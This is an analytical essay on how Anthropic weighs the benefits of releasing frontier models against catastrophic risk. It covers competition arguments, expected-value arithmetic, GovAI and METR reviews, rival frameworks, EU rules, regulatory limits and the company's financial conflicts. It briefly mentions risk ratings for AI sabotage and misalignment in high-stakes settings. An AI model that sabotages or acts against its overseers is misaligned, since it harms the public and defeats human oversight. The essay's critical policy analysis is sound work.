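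By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for sabotage and similar misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", mainly because it was less certain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists the benefits the company named in that month's report, including delaying the wide release of a powerful model, refusing some surveillance and weapons work, supporting several state safety laws, and disclosing its own mistakes. Anthropic again concluded that it passed the cost-benefit test. "Obviously they cannot be objective about this," thezvi commented, though he saw some merit in several of the claims.

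Anthropic quantified one of the dangers, citing estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade for the chance that someone uses a new biological weapon far worse than Covid-19. Even a 400-fold range is useful because a reader can test whether a benefit would outweigh the risk at either end, but the benefits on thezvi's list have no such range.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives concrete figures. Anthropic's AI, Claude, helped security workers find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It also cut the time the World Health Organization's Africa office needs for a report on an Ebola outbreak from up to a day to under an hour. In Burkina Faso, Claude turned clinic registers into digital charts that revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These figures are better evidence than user counts, but like Collins's predictions about genetic tests, they do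 not include lives saved. They also don't show what would have happened without Claude, and a rival's model could probably have read the clinic registers too.

### If others will build it anyway

Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In February, Anthropic thought this had not yet happened but probably would.

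If Anthropic's departure would make AI more dangerous, the company needs no other benefit to justify staying. People often make the weaker claim that one company's model adds little danger because a rival would soon release something similar. If that is true, the model also adds little benefit, because patients and businesses would get much the same from the rival.

Suppose that several companies together create a 10% risk of extinction and would otherwise make life 5% better. If one of them left, the risk would fall to 9.9% and the gain to 4.8%. That company could make its work look easily justified by comparing the 0.1 percentage points of risk it adds with the break-even risk for the whole 5% gain, which is also 4.8%. But only 0.2 points of the gain depend on the company, which justifies at most 0.17 points of added risk, so its work is only narrowly justified. If it contributed only 0.1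 points of the gain, the limit would be about 0.09 points and it should leave.

A company may pass this test even if the industry as a whole fails it. In this example, the expected value with all the companies operating is 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945 times that of ordinary life, so people would be better off if all the companies stopped. Yet each company could truthfully report that leaving on its own would make things slightly worse. Anthropic's February report assesses risk both for the company alone and for an industry in which every company behaved as it does. It assesses benefits only for the company, so nobody can use it to judge whether the industry as a whole is worth the risk.

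Competition also shrinks the gains in Bostrom's model. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths from launch, and that without Anthropic it would arrive three months later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15.5 million people would die during that delay, or 0.19% of the world's population. For people now alive, Anthropic's contribution would therefore justify at most about 0.19 percentage points of extra extinction risk, compared with 97% when the choice is between launching now and never. If the delay were one month, the limit would be 0.06 points. An error in the estimated benefit again causes a proportional error in the acceptable risk.

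A company's share of the risk is also hard to estimate. Anthropic concedes that its progress may speed up its rivals, some of whom train their models on Claude's answers. It calls these effects a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. Faster rivals would also deliver benefits sooner, but everyone would have less time for safety research.

The policy is stricter when competition does not justify taking more risk. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can. A similar rule applies if all its close rivals have strong safeguards. Neither rule has an exception for large benefits. In effect, Anthropic accepts a limit on risk if there is no race, and it compares risks with benefits only because it expects a race.

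How rivals would respond to a pause therefore matters, and the evidence is mixed. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks, apparently without losing its place among the leaders, though two weeks is too short to show how a long pause would affect its position. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace development of the most capable systems. If companies agreed to do so, none could justify its own speed by pointing to the others.

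### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They worried most that it dropped the implied commitment to pause. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A Risk Report that admits a high risk but defends the release will not cause the same reaction.

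They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused when necessary and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think dropping the promise and explaining why was better than either. The old policy had also discouraged candour, because declaring a model dangerous would have obliged Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

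The new policy also creates a temptation to overstate benefits. Anthropic expects its account of benefits to matter more "if and when risks rise", which is also when it would have the most to lose from concluding that the benefits don't justify the risk. Without numbers, it could respond to a higher risk by describing the benefits more enthusiastically, and outsiders would find it hard to show that the balance had changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi makes the related complaint that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release.

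### Other companies and the European Union

OpenAI instead relies on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case can succeed or fail without any estimate of benefit. OpenAI introduced them in its November 2026 account of its risk management, where it also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Meta's 2025 framework comes closer to Anthropic's policy, since Meta promised to consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release a model. Meta also set a level of risk at which it would stop development. Google counted benefits indirectly in its original 2024 framework, warning that safeguards could slow innovation and reduce access, and that it had to balance these losses against safety. Neither company gave a formula for weighing benefits against risks.

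Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within the limit. They don't have to show that the model will bring any benefit.

### Setting the limit first

Benefits still influence a fixed limit, because whoever sets it must decide how strict to be. Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in that decision.

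A regulator has to decide how much possible harm to accept for a given benefit and how much weight to give the cost of safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident that would kill a million people by 0.01 percentage points. It saves 100 lives on average, which at $10 million a life is worth $1 billion, just enough to justify the cost. The regulator also has to decide how to deal with uncertainty, since a strict limit will block some safe systems and a loose one will allow some dangerous ones.

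Regulators of nuclear power and aviation mostly settle these questions before anyone applies for approval. American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure adequate protection of the public regardless of cost, and the commission weighs costs against benefits only for improvements beyond that level. An aircraft maker cannot get a looser limit on catastrophic failures by showing that its new plane would make tickets cheaper.

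Setting the limit first has practical advantages. The regulator needs to examine only the risk of each design, which engineers can estimate from component tests and millions of hours of operation. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether Strauss was right about cheap electricity. Any one design also adds little benefit, because passengers can usually take another plane. And some people at risk, such as those living under a flight path, may gain nothing from the flight.

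Such limits are harder to apply to AI because it lacks a long operating record. But estimates of AI's benefits are at least as uncertain as estimates of its risk, so adding them to the calculation doesn't solve the problem. A fixed limit could still do harm if it blocked a system that would save many lives. Koessler and colleagues would allow a looser limit for greater benefits, which could prevent this as long as the regulator defined what counts as proof of a benefit before any company applied.

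### Who estimates the benefit

The companies that profit from AI now also estimate its benefits. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, critics published a statement about the company's risk-taking. The statement, led by the Center for AI Safety, which also publishes the newsletter, now has over 1,000 signatories.

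Anthropic's valuation shows how far a company's interests can differ from the public's. At the same value of life, a 0.002% risk of extinction is an expected loss of about $1.6 trillion, slightly more than all of Anthropic's shares were worth. The shareholders would bear only a tiny part of that loss, and they have a strong reason to favor a generous estimate of the benefit.

Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). It also presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Both statements could be sincere, but in the second Anthropic treats its commercial success as a public benefit, which makes strategic exaggeration hard to detect.

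AI companies reply that they know the technology best. That is a good reason to let them describe what their models can do, but a weaker reason to let them estimate the benefits. The benefits depend largely on clinical trials and on how businesses reorganize their work, and doctors, regulators and economists know more about both than AI companies do. Amodei's call to slow down suggests, however, that the companies' leaders do not always put speed first.

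Outside reviewers have so far concentrated on the risks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. Under its policy, Anthropic lets formal reviewers disagree with any key claim and asks them for advice on reducing risks, but doesn't specifically ask them to check the benefits.

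Under the White House commitments of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without checking whether the promised benefits are real. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors.

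Auditors could check the benefits companies claim if companies made testable predictions. Anthropic could predict in one Risk Report how many hospitals will use a tool within a year and how much treatment should improve, then report the result. Development banks do this for road projects. Anthropic could also ask someone with no stake in the company to estimate how much of the improvement a rival's model would have brought anyway.
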